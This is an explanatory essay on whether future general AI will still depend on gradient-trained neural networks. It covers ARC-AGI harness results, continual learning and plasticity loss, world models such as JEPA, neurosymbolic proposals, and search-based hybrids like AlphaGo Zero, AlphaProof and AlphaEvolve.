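Harnesses can do much more than preserve reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing any weights. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves, and they reran low-scoring games at a stronger setting and kept the better result. Public games are also a weak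 test of a harness because its designers can study them. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The dispute hardly matters for the component claim, because none of these harnesses would work without the network. The core claim is harder to judge. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it a memory but no ideas about the game, so Astra's 99.9% is still mostly due to a gradient-trained network and the text it writes. With Schema, the network wrote the programs, but people supplied the strategy of writing and testing them.

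Replacing the network with something else is a better way to judge how much it contributes. Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried this on ARC-AGI-2, using a program search with no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they report a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. That is impressive for the price, but it is only a little over half the 24.03% that won the 2025 contest, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same version of the test.

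Chollet's premise may still be true of a single pass through a network, but it was a mistake to apply it to the whole system. After each pass, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long chain of reasoning contains thousands of discrete choices. By choosing these tokens, a network trained by backpropagation can carry out the steps of a program, or write a program for a computer to run. Step-by-step reasoning overcomes the limits on parity in the same way.

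ARC Prize (2025) credited progress to reasoning systems and to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its answer, but rejected the sufficiency claim, maintaining that AGI would still need new ideas. Its next test, due in early 2027, targets what the organisers call the invention gap. According to Faisal, they think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and they want tasks that require new ideas. We can't tell from the present scores whether choosing the right problem and the right concepts takes a different skill from solving ARC-AGI-3 or more of the same skill.

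### Fractured representations

A network might also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compare networks that produce the same picture but learned to do so in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws an image.

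The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program randomly altered the networks that produced them to make the next generation. Over many generations, visitors arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple without aiming for any particular picture. Kumar and his co-authors then used gradient descent to train randomly initialized networks of the same architecture to reproduce those images.

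The two networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull but represented it differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye, and the same parts of the network produced both sides of the face. In the gradient-trained network, changing one weight usually distorted the whole picture in no meaningful way. The paper calls this second kind of representation fractured, because one idea is scattered across unconnected parts, and entangled, because one part affects unrelated things. The paper hypothesises that large models also have such representations, and that this limits their creativity, generalisation and ability to keep learning.

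The experiment shows that two networks can produce identical images and differ greatly in what they could easily do next, but it doesn't show that gradient descent caused the difference. The Picbreeder networks started simple, grew slowly and had no target, and people picked the ones worth keeping. The gradient-trained networks were trained to reproduce one finished picture. Nothing in a single picture of a skull would lead a network to treat the mouth as something that opens, whereas thousands of skulls with different expressions would. Older evidence also suggests that the target matters. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to use evolution to reproduce pictures from Picbreeder, and usually failed.

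Large models offer mixed evidence on whether representations are fractured. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that it used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. If that trend is general, scale makes representations less fractured. But when the model added two numbers, it used one route to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, while its explanation described the method taught in schools instead.

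Ning's puzzle games provide some later behavioural evidence. A model with fractured knowledge should do well on familiar mechanics and badly when a game recombines them, as Opus 5 did. Too little practice would produce the same result, so the games can't show which explanation is right. A direct test would train two large networks to the same accuracy, one on a fixed target and one through a sequence of tasks that builds up from simple parts, then compare their internal features and how fast they learn something new. Backpropagation could train both, so if the second network were clearly better, developers would have a reason to change what they train on and in what order, but not to give up gradients.

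## Can a gradient-trained network keep learning after deployment?

The puzzles and games in the previous section test whether a system can work out a new rule within minutes. General AI would also have to keep learning for years, because no training set contains next year's tax law or the habits of future customers. Companies now freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. When they have a lot of new data, they usually discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this may cost millions of dollars each time (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*).

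Training can continue after deployment, but this can fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, new training destroys old skills. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new.

### Why new training erases old skills

A network with two inputs and no hidden units is enough to show forgetting:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, so the network already does the old task, which is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. The new task is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the gradient for w₂ is zero when x₂ is 0. The network now solves the new task but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but gradient descent didn't reach them because the loss no longer included the old task.

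Rehearsal, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, does lead to those weights, but it requires storing the old data and training on it again. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this by adding a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. However, the penalty also makes the new task harder to learn. If it is as strong as the new task's loss, w₁ stops at 2 and w₂ stays at 1, so the network outputs 3 on the old task and 2 on the new one and is wrong by 1 on both. Both methods keep gradient descent and change only the loss.

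### Why a long-trained network learns badly

Loss of plasticity would be a problem even if nobody needed the old skills. A fresh network and one that has already learned 1,000 tasks differ only in their weights, so Dohare and colleagues examined how the weights change as a network learns more tasks.

Some units die, meaning that they output zero for every example. As the first section showed, a unit that outputs zero gets a gradient of zero, so gradient descent can't change its incoming weights to revive it. In one experiment, up to 25% of the units died over 800 tasks. The weights also grow, which can make the loss curve steeply in some directions and gently in others. A step small enough for the steep directions then makes slow progress in the gentle ones. Finally, many units come to respond alike, so the network starts each new task with fewer distinct features to build on.

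These changes can't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, made it worse without making any of the changes noticeably worse. The Adam optimizer also made it worse, and around 60% of the units died. Engineers chose both techniques because they work well when a network is trained once.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare and colleagues built their main test from the ImageNet photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times, then classified 200 new ones before moving on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on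 an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The lower figure is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs of picture types, one after another | Accuracy fell from 89% to 77% | No lasting fall, and the best result of any method tested |
| Sorting images into 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100 | Ended 5% below a network retrained from scratch | No loss of plasticity; final accuracy of 76% |
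| A simulated ant learning to walk on an unchanging floor | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed | Kept improving for all 50 million steps, with a slight penalty on large weights |

The ant's collapse is the most worrying result, because nothing in its surroundings changed. After 20 million steps, the ant with standard training failed in every attempt. An agent that learns by trial and error gets different data as its behaviour changes, so its task shifts even in a fixed world.

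### How continual backpropagation works

Continual backpropagation adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. Run the network, compute the loss and change the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Update a usefulness score for every hidden unit.
3. At long intervals, find the unit with the lowest score among those that have had time to learn.
4. Give that unit new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, and reset its age and score.

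The score is a running average:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 to the average. A low score means the rest of the network hardly uses the unit, so replacing it does little damage. The new unit has no effect on the output until gradient descent changes its outgoing weights. It also starts with a score of zero, so without a minimum age it would be replaced next. Replacement is rare. In the experiment with 100 classes, the last layer had 512 units, and about one was replaced every 200 updates.

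Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a random component for continual learning, but their own results are less clear-cut. On the picture pairs, a simple penalty on large weights kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks with no added randomness, though the same penalty only partly solved the problem in another test. Continual backpropagation repairs gradient descent by adding random resets, which supply new starting points. Backpropagation still does the learning, which is why they say the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning".

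### Language models lose plasticity more slowly

Those networks were small by current standards. One of the researchers later tested transformers at the AI company Zyphra. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, excluding their token tables. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

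At first, practice in other languages helped with Vietnamese. Every model eventually began to get worse at learning it, but the larger ones held out longer. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

tasks before the decline = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.8269

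Each task is 5 billion tokens, so a model with 1 billion weights should begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion weights after about 9 trillion. Doubling the number of weights makes the decline start only 77% later, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem.

The delay may still be long enough in practice. A model with 7 billion weights that learned from 100 tokens every second would take nearly 3,000 years to get through 9 trillion tokens. Pretraining would count toward that total, because the three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. The formula is also extrapolated from much smaller models, and it describes training on text, whereas the ant stopped learning after a few million steps. But the effect in language models was small enough that differences between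 the languages often hid it, while the picture classifier lost 12 percentage points of accuracy.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also found only a limited loss when language models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, then short programs, then general questions. Three tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, since the image classifiers also did well at first.

It isn't clear that continual backpropagation would help large transformers. In Zyphra's model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive, a problem that resets might fix. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. All the models also trained with weight decay, which is similar to the penalty that had worked on pictures. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues discuss resets as a possible remedy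 but did not test them.

### Sutton and Javed's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson" and co-wrote the 2024 study, thinks deep learning needs fundamentally new ideas. He calls its current form "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto.

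Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. Faster computers don't remove the problem, because they also let an agent sense the world in more detail. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that such an agent must keep deciding what to remember and what to forget. It contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same model of reality. A network with that model could handle new situations without further training.

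Sutton and Javed are surely right that some knowledge can't be learned in advance. Even a perfect model of physics and language wouldn't include what a client said this morning. But this only means that something in the system has to change during use, and that could be a file of notes rather than the network itself.

Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this. The picture classifiers never had to return to an earlier pair of classes, and in the test with a growing number of classes, the researchers kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Continual backpropagation could even make forgetting worse. Its usefulness score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a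 unit that stores how to ski would score low all summer and might be reset before winter. A cure would need a way to recognise units that will be needed again.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Oak, Sutton's plan for a complete reinforcement-learning agent in which every part learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size. This could reduce forgetting, since a weight that holds something reliable could get a tiny step size. The agent also builds abstractions in five stages, which NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists. For example, a household robot might notice that doors can be open or closed, set itself the task of opening one, learn a routine for doing it, learn to predict the routine's results, and use those predictions to plan a trip across the house.

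All this is a design, and Oak Lab's most striking goal is even further off. The lab wants a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Current chips are poorly suited to this. If an agent updates all its weights after every token, each two-byte weight takes part in about 6 operations, or 3 per byte. An H100 needs about 300 operations per byte read from memory to use its full computing capacity, so around 99% of that capacity would be idle. The agent would have to learn in batches, change only a few weights at a time, or run on different hardware.

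Oak's outline doesn't rule out backpropagation, and a separate step size for every weight suits some form of gradient descent. But Sutton's call for a thorough reworking also allows for a different learning rule. If Oak learned everything from experience by such a rule, with no pretraining by backpropagation, the component claim would be false for it.

### A controller that decides how to learn

When today's models learn, engineers choose the data, the order of the training stages and when to stop. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, want the system to make these choices itself. They compare it to a toddler with a new toy, who may shake it, watch another child use it, or ask an adult.

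Their proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. System B learns from the results of its actions. The two systems help each other. System A can reduce a camera image to the few facts that matter for choosing an action, and System B can turn an object over so that System A gets images of the back. System M, the controller, monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, rather than images or movements. It uses these signals to decide which system should learn, from which data, and when to replay old experiences from memory.

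Dupoux and colleagues call the proposal a blueprint, and parts of it already exist. For example, game-playing programs combine a learned model of the game with planning, but engineers still decide how these programs learn. System M would have hardwired rules, like an instinct. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* explains that an evolutionary search would find these rules over millions of simulated lifetimes. This would take a lot of computation, because testing each version of System M means simulating an agent's learning over a whole lifetime.

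This evolutionary search would replace the engineers' decisions but not gradient descent. System A lowers a prediction loss, and System B learns by gradient descent or reinforcement. If both were gradient-trained networks, removing them would leave System M with nothing to control. Replaying old experiences could also reduce forgetting, as rehearsal does, but System M doesn't by itself stop units from dying.

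### Fixed weights with notes, or weights that change during use

Another option is to freeze the weights and let the system learn through its context and notes. This avoids both failures, because without further weight updates the network doesn't forget its earlier training or become harder to train. It can also work very well over short periods, as when GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gradient descent trained the network but plays no part in this later learning.

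Models can also forget what they learn from context. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) asked models to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the prompt. A model with fixed weights could translate when it was given one language at a time. When it was given both in succession, its translations were almost as poor as they were without the material.

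Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, blame a gap in the transformer's memory. During use, its attention steps respond to every token, but the weights of the small ordinary networks in each layer never change. The group's network, Hope, addresses this with a chain of small networks that update at different rates. One might change its weights every 512 tokens and another every few thousand. Those that update more often adapt faster but keep what they learn for less time. In the language test, a version with three extra levels of memory almost recovered the score the fixed-weight model reached on each language separately.

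Unlike ordinary language models, Hope keeps using gradient descent as it processes text. Ordinary training sets the starting weights, and each of Hope's small networks then keeps taking gradient steps on its own loss. Developers can also convert an existing model, as Behrouz and colleagues did with Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion weights. On three tests that kept adding new categories of text, the converted models outperformed both learning from the prompt and elastic weight consolidation.

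They also trained networks from scratch. The perplexity and average accuracy below come from models with 1.3 billion weights, and the retrieval scores come from a separate set of experiments:

| Network | What changes as it reads | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average on eight language tests | Finding a long random code in 16,000 tokens | Finding the right item among several in 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
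| Transformer | Its stored context | 17.92 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| RWKV-7 | A table of numbers of fixed size | 18.44 | 55.3% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Titans | A small memory network | 15.60 | 56.8% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Hope | Several small networks at different rates | 14.39 | 58.0% | 24.8% | 14.8% |

Hope predicted text best, but the transformer was much better at finding exact details, because it keeps every token while Hope has to compress them. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's attention scored 42.4% and 60.8% on the two retrieval tests, about the same as the transformer. Updating weights doesn't always improve prediction. Test-time training, an earlier method that also takes gradient steps while reading, had a perplexity of 18.42, slightly worse than the transformer's.

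Hope's advantage may be greatest over very long stretches of text. On questions about facts scattered through long texts, it still did well at 10 million tokens, whereas large models with fixed weights failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. But Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned Hope on the task and not the large models, and they warn that without fine-tuning Hope's performance can drop significantly. They also ran all these comparisons themselves. A model with a billion weights should begin to lose plasticity only after trillions of tokens, far more than the 10 million tested, so it isn't known whether Hope would avoid that problem.

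Cost may decide how companies combine these methods. Serving thousands of customers is cheaper when they all share one set of weights. If every customer's copy learns different things, each copy has to be stored and read from memory separately. A company could limit the expense by letting only a small part of the network change for each customer and keeping exact details in notes.

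## Would new ideas replace neural networks or be joined to them?

Most of the proposals for continual learning keep a gradient-trained network and change what surrounds it or how it updates. Three well-known critics of language models, Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever, think AI needs larger changes. LeCun and Marcus have published enough to show how much of their systems would still learn by backpropagation, but Sutskever hasn't.

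### LeCun's alternative to predicting every pixel

LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works from video and other sensor data. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of each blade of grass, even if only the path of a moving object matters.

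A joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next frame instead. It has two networks. The encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor takes the current embedding and an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and estimates the embedding of the next frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small version with this loss:

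loss = squared distance between predicted and actual embeddings + λ × penalty

Without the penalty, the networks could reach zero loss without learning anything, because the encoder could turn every frame into a list of zeros and the predictor could always predict zeros. This failure is called collapse. To prevent it, the training program takes many embeddings, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. Identical embeddings would form a single spike, so the penalty would be large. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

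Backpropagation carries the gradient of both terms through the predictor and the encoder, which are both transformers. This version of LeCun's alternative to language models therefore keeps neural networks, transformers and backpropagation, but changes the training objective and the data.

### From predictions to a robot's movements

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, is a much larger example. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having a predictor estimate their embeddings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. To make a robot do something, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the system repeats these steps:

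1. The encoder computes embeddings of the goal picture and the camera's current view.
2. A search program samples hundreds of possible actions at random.
3. The predictor estimates the embedding that each action would lead to, and the program measures its distance from the goal.
4. The program samples new actions close to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the chosen action, and the camera takes a new picture.

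Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots had not appeared in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that outputs actions directly:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the two systems differed in training as well as in whether they planned. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate goals. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

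Longer plans are harder because the predictor's errors build up as it predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The first problem, which LeCun's approach has to overcome, is similar to one he and his co-authors criticize in language models, whose errors they expect to "diverge exponentially with prediction length", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

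Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, try to overcome this problem with several levels of prediction. Each level looks twice as far ahead per step as the level below, and has its own embeddings. In a simulated maze, the top level plans a rough route for a four-legged "ant". The first state on that route becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the level that moves the legs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning.

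Most of the gain required both parts of the design. When the planner used the top level's embeddings to measure progress but didn't break the route into stages, it succeeded only 22% of the time. A version that used stages but shared one set of embeddings among all levels did a little over half as well as the full system. The higher levels had learned to keep the ant's position and drop the pose of its legs, because nobody can predict a leg's position far in advance. But adding a third level made results worse on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues tested plans on video from real robots but didn't run them on a robot.

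H-JEPA trains its neural networks by gradient descent. Its planner then keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to improve the actions. Without the networks, the planner could not predict what an action does.

It isn't clear how faithful these world models are. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero that, under certain conditions, a JEPA recovers the variables that generated its data. In their test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the embeddings explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the training data covered all positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. A robot that collects most of its data while doing useful tasks may therefore learn a poor model of everything else.

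LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop this approach, and the company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, reports that LeCun has indicated there may be no product for about five years. If his approach produces the first general AI, both the component claim and the core claim will probably be true, since the published designs put nearly all the knowledge in gradient-trained networks rather than in the short search program.

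### Marcus wants to add symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to change more of the system, and since the late 1990s he has used a simple example to explain why. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but all of them are even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, the network will probably output 1110. Because the last input was always 0 during training, the weights attached to it got a gradient of zero and never changed, like w₂ in the earlier example of forgetting. A symbolic rule such as "output whatever came in" uses a variable, so it works for any number.

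A network that used the same weights for every digit could copy 1111 correctly. Marcus could reply that its designers had built in part of the rule. Nobody knows whether a general AI could learn enough of these rules for itself or would need people to add a mechanism for variables.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid that combines large-scale learning with operations on symbols. It would also have a large store of general knowledge, methods for reasoning with it, and an internal model of the current situation. For a story about a robbery, this model would record who has the money and update the record when somebody takes it. Marcus considers such explicit records essential for reliable reasoning.

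But he has never proposed doing without neural networks. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that other techniques must supplement deep learning to reach general AI, and wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning." If the first general AI follows his plan, the component claim will probably be true. Whether the core claim is true would depend on how much of the work the symbolic parts do, which he doesn't specify.

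It is also unclear what would fulfill Marcus's prediction. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they could write and run code. By that standard, a language model with a calculator is already a hybrid, and almost everyone can agree that general AI will be one. Marcus and his opponents disagree more clearly about whether engineers need to design symbolic machinery into the system or a trained network can learn to use ordinary software.

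### Sutskever's undisclosed method

Sutskever co-authored the 2012 image-recognition work that revived neural networks, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he said it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

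He thought making models 100 times bigger would help but would not transform what they can do. His main concern was that they generalise much worse than people, which might explain why a model can do well on difficult tests and then fail at ordinary work. He soon clarified that he expected scaling to keep improving models, but that something important would still be missing. He said his company was working on it, but he would not give details.

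Sutskever therefore rejects the sufficiency claim, but he has said little publicly about the other two claims. His career and his interest in big computers suggest that he is still training neural networks. They don't reveal whether his new idea is an objective, an architecture or a different learning rule, so his views shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

### Search and learning in existing hybrids

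Hybrids that combine networks with search or symbolic checking already exist, so it is possible to compare how they perform with and without each part. They divide the work in different ways:

| System | What proposes | What checks | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Random sampling | The network's predictions | The network's weights, before use |
| AlphaGo Zero | The network | The network's estimates, combined by a tree search, and the final result of the game | The network's weights |
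| AlphaGeometry | A language model, which adds points and lines to a diagram | A symbolic program that derives geometric facts | The model's weights, before use |
| AlphaProof | A network that suggests the next step of a proof | Lean, a program that verifies proofs | The network's weights, sometimes during work on a problem |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models that edit a program | A scoring program written by people | The collection of programs, while the weights stay fixed |

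AlphaGo Zero (Silver and colleagues, 2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, a tree search explores possible continuations, and at each position it tries the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

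where P is the network's probability for that move and c is a constant. The search therefore tries the network's favourite moves early. Each visit to a move shrinks its second term, so the search turns to other moves unless the results are good.

Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities match each move's share of the visits and its estimates match the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search better.

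Silver and colleagues measured the strength of the full system and of the network alone. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage means winning about 76% of games:

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
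| Crazy Stone, which used search without a deep network | About 1,900 |

Without search, the network plays almost as well as the system that beat the European champion. Adding search raises its rating by 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. But search without a deep network had produced a much weaker player than the network alone.

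These figures don't exactly separate the network's contribution from that of search, because the network had already learned from millions of searches. A network can learn a great deal from search in this way. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate the judgements of a strong chess program. Without looking ahead at all, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

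### Proofs with and without a checker

AlphaGeometry (Trinh and colleagues, 2024) solves school olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic program can derive every consequence of a diagram, but many proofs need an extra point or line that isn't in the question. A language model suggests these additions. The full system solved 25 of 30 problems. The symbolic program alone solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules for adding points.

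AlphaProof (Hubert and colleagues, 2025) handles other parts of mathematics. A network suggests the next step, the proof checker Lean rejects it if it is invalid, and completed proofs become training data. For the most difficult problems, the system generates millions of variations and trains on them before returning to the original. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it reached a silver medallist's score, though it took days and people had translated the problems into Lean's formal language.

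No published version of AlphaProof replaces its network with a good non-neural alternative. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) gives a rough idea of what to expect from one. A hand-written search procedure for Lean proved 18% of the test problems, which come mostly from school competitions, and an early language model proved 25% in one attempt. By 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also a language model that works with Lean, could prove nearly all of them. Part of that difference comes from computing power and effort that nobody has devoted to the hand-written procedure.

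Language models can still solve hard mathematical problems without a formal proof checker. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without Lean. DeepMind's Aletheia (Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write proofs, look for errors in them and revise them. Its developers tried it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and it solved four open questions on its own.

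But a neural checker makes mistakes. When mathematicians graded 200 of Aletheia's candidate answers to the Erdős problems, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though the system had checked its own work. Lean would have rejected all 137 if the questions had been translated into it correctly. A formal checker therefore adds reliability that the network doesn't yet have, and it may be needed more as proofs become too long for people to read.

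### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) starts with a program and a way to score it. Language models suggest edits, and the system runs each new version and stores the best ones in a database, which supplies the models with examples for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. In 2026, Nagda and colleagues used it to raise the known lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each. Ramsey numbers concern the patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large network of connections.

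AlphaEvolve relies on models trained by backpropagation to suggest edits, although this search itself involves no gradient steps. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues replaced the mixture of models with a single small one, and also when they stopped the system from building on earlier programs.

The evolutionary part may be easier to replace than the language model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares code-evolution systems with simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best. The simpler methods did as well or better on mathematical bounds, AI agent design and machine-learning competitions, but they still needed the language model and the scoring program.

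### Why search needs good guesses

These hybrids use a trained network to suggest where to look for an answer, because there are too many possible answers to try them all. The network can't guarantee an answer, so the hybrids rely on search and checking to find one and show that it is right.

Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, each step has 1,000 plausible options, and only one option is right. There are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. If a network picks the right option with probability p at each step, a complete attempt succeeds with probability p²⁰, so it takes about 1/p²⁰ attempts on average:

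| Chance of the right step | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (random choice) | 10⁶⁰ |
| 10% | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | About 1 million |
| 90% | About 8 |

The checker makes the second half of this table useful. A network that is right half the time at each step almost never produces a correct proof on its first attempt. If a checker can test a million attempts, the system will probably find a correct one.

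Faster computers don't easily make up for worse guesses. If a computer could make a billion attempts instead of a million, the network would need only a 35% chance of guessing the right step instead of 50%, but its guesses would still have to be 350 times as likely to be right as random ones.

Breaking the problem into parts helps much more. If the proof had four parts of five steps, and the program could check each part separately, the 50% network would need only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 attempts. Random choice would still need about 4 × 10¹⁵. H-JEPA uses the same principle when it divides a route into stages. However, choosing useful stages is often the difficult part.

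Real problems usually have more than one solution, and some wrong steps are easy to rule out, so the calculation exaggerates how hard random search is. It also doesn't show that good guesses must come from a neural network. Hand-written rules would work just as well if their guesses were equally good.

### Could the network become a small, replaceable part?

Geometry provides the best evidence that new ideas could replace neural networks. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan et al., 2025) describes a solver with no neural network. The solver adds points according to hand-written rules and solved 28 of 30 problems, while AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of the same 30. Even adding points at random reached the level of a silver medallist. AlphaGeometry's language model had seemed essential in 2024 because the rules available then were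 much worse. The result of replacing a network with the best available alternative can therefore change within a year.

The chess program Stockfish shows how a network can be both necessary and minor. In 2020 its developers added a small gradient-trained network to judge positions. They reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the old one, which used a hand-written formula and could already beat any human player. The developers later removed the formula, so deleting the network now would leave Stockfish unable to judge positions and therefore useless. But if someone replaced the network with the old formula, Stockfish would still be better than any person.

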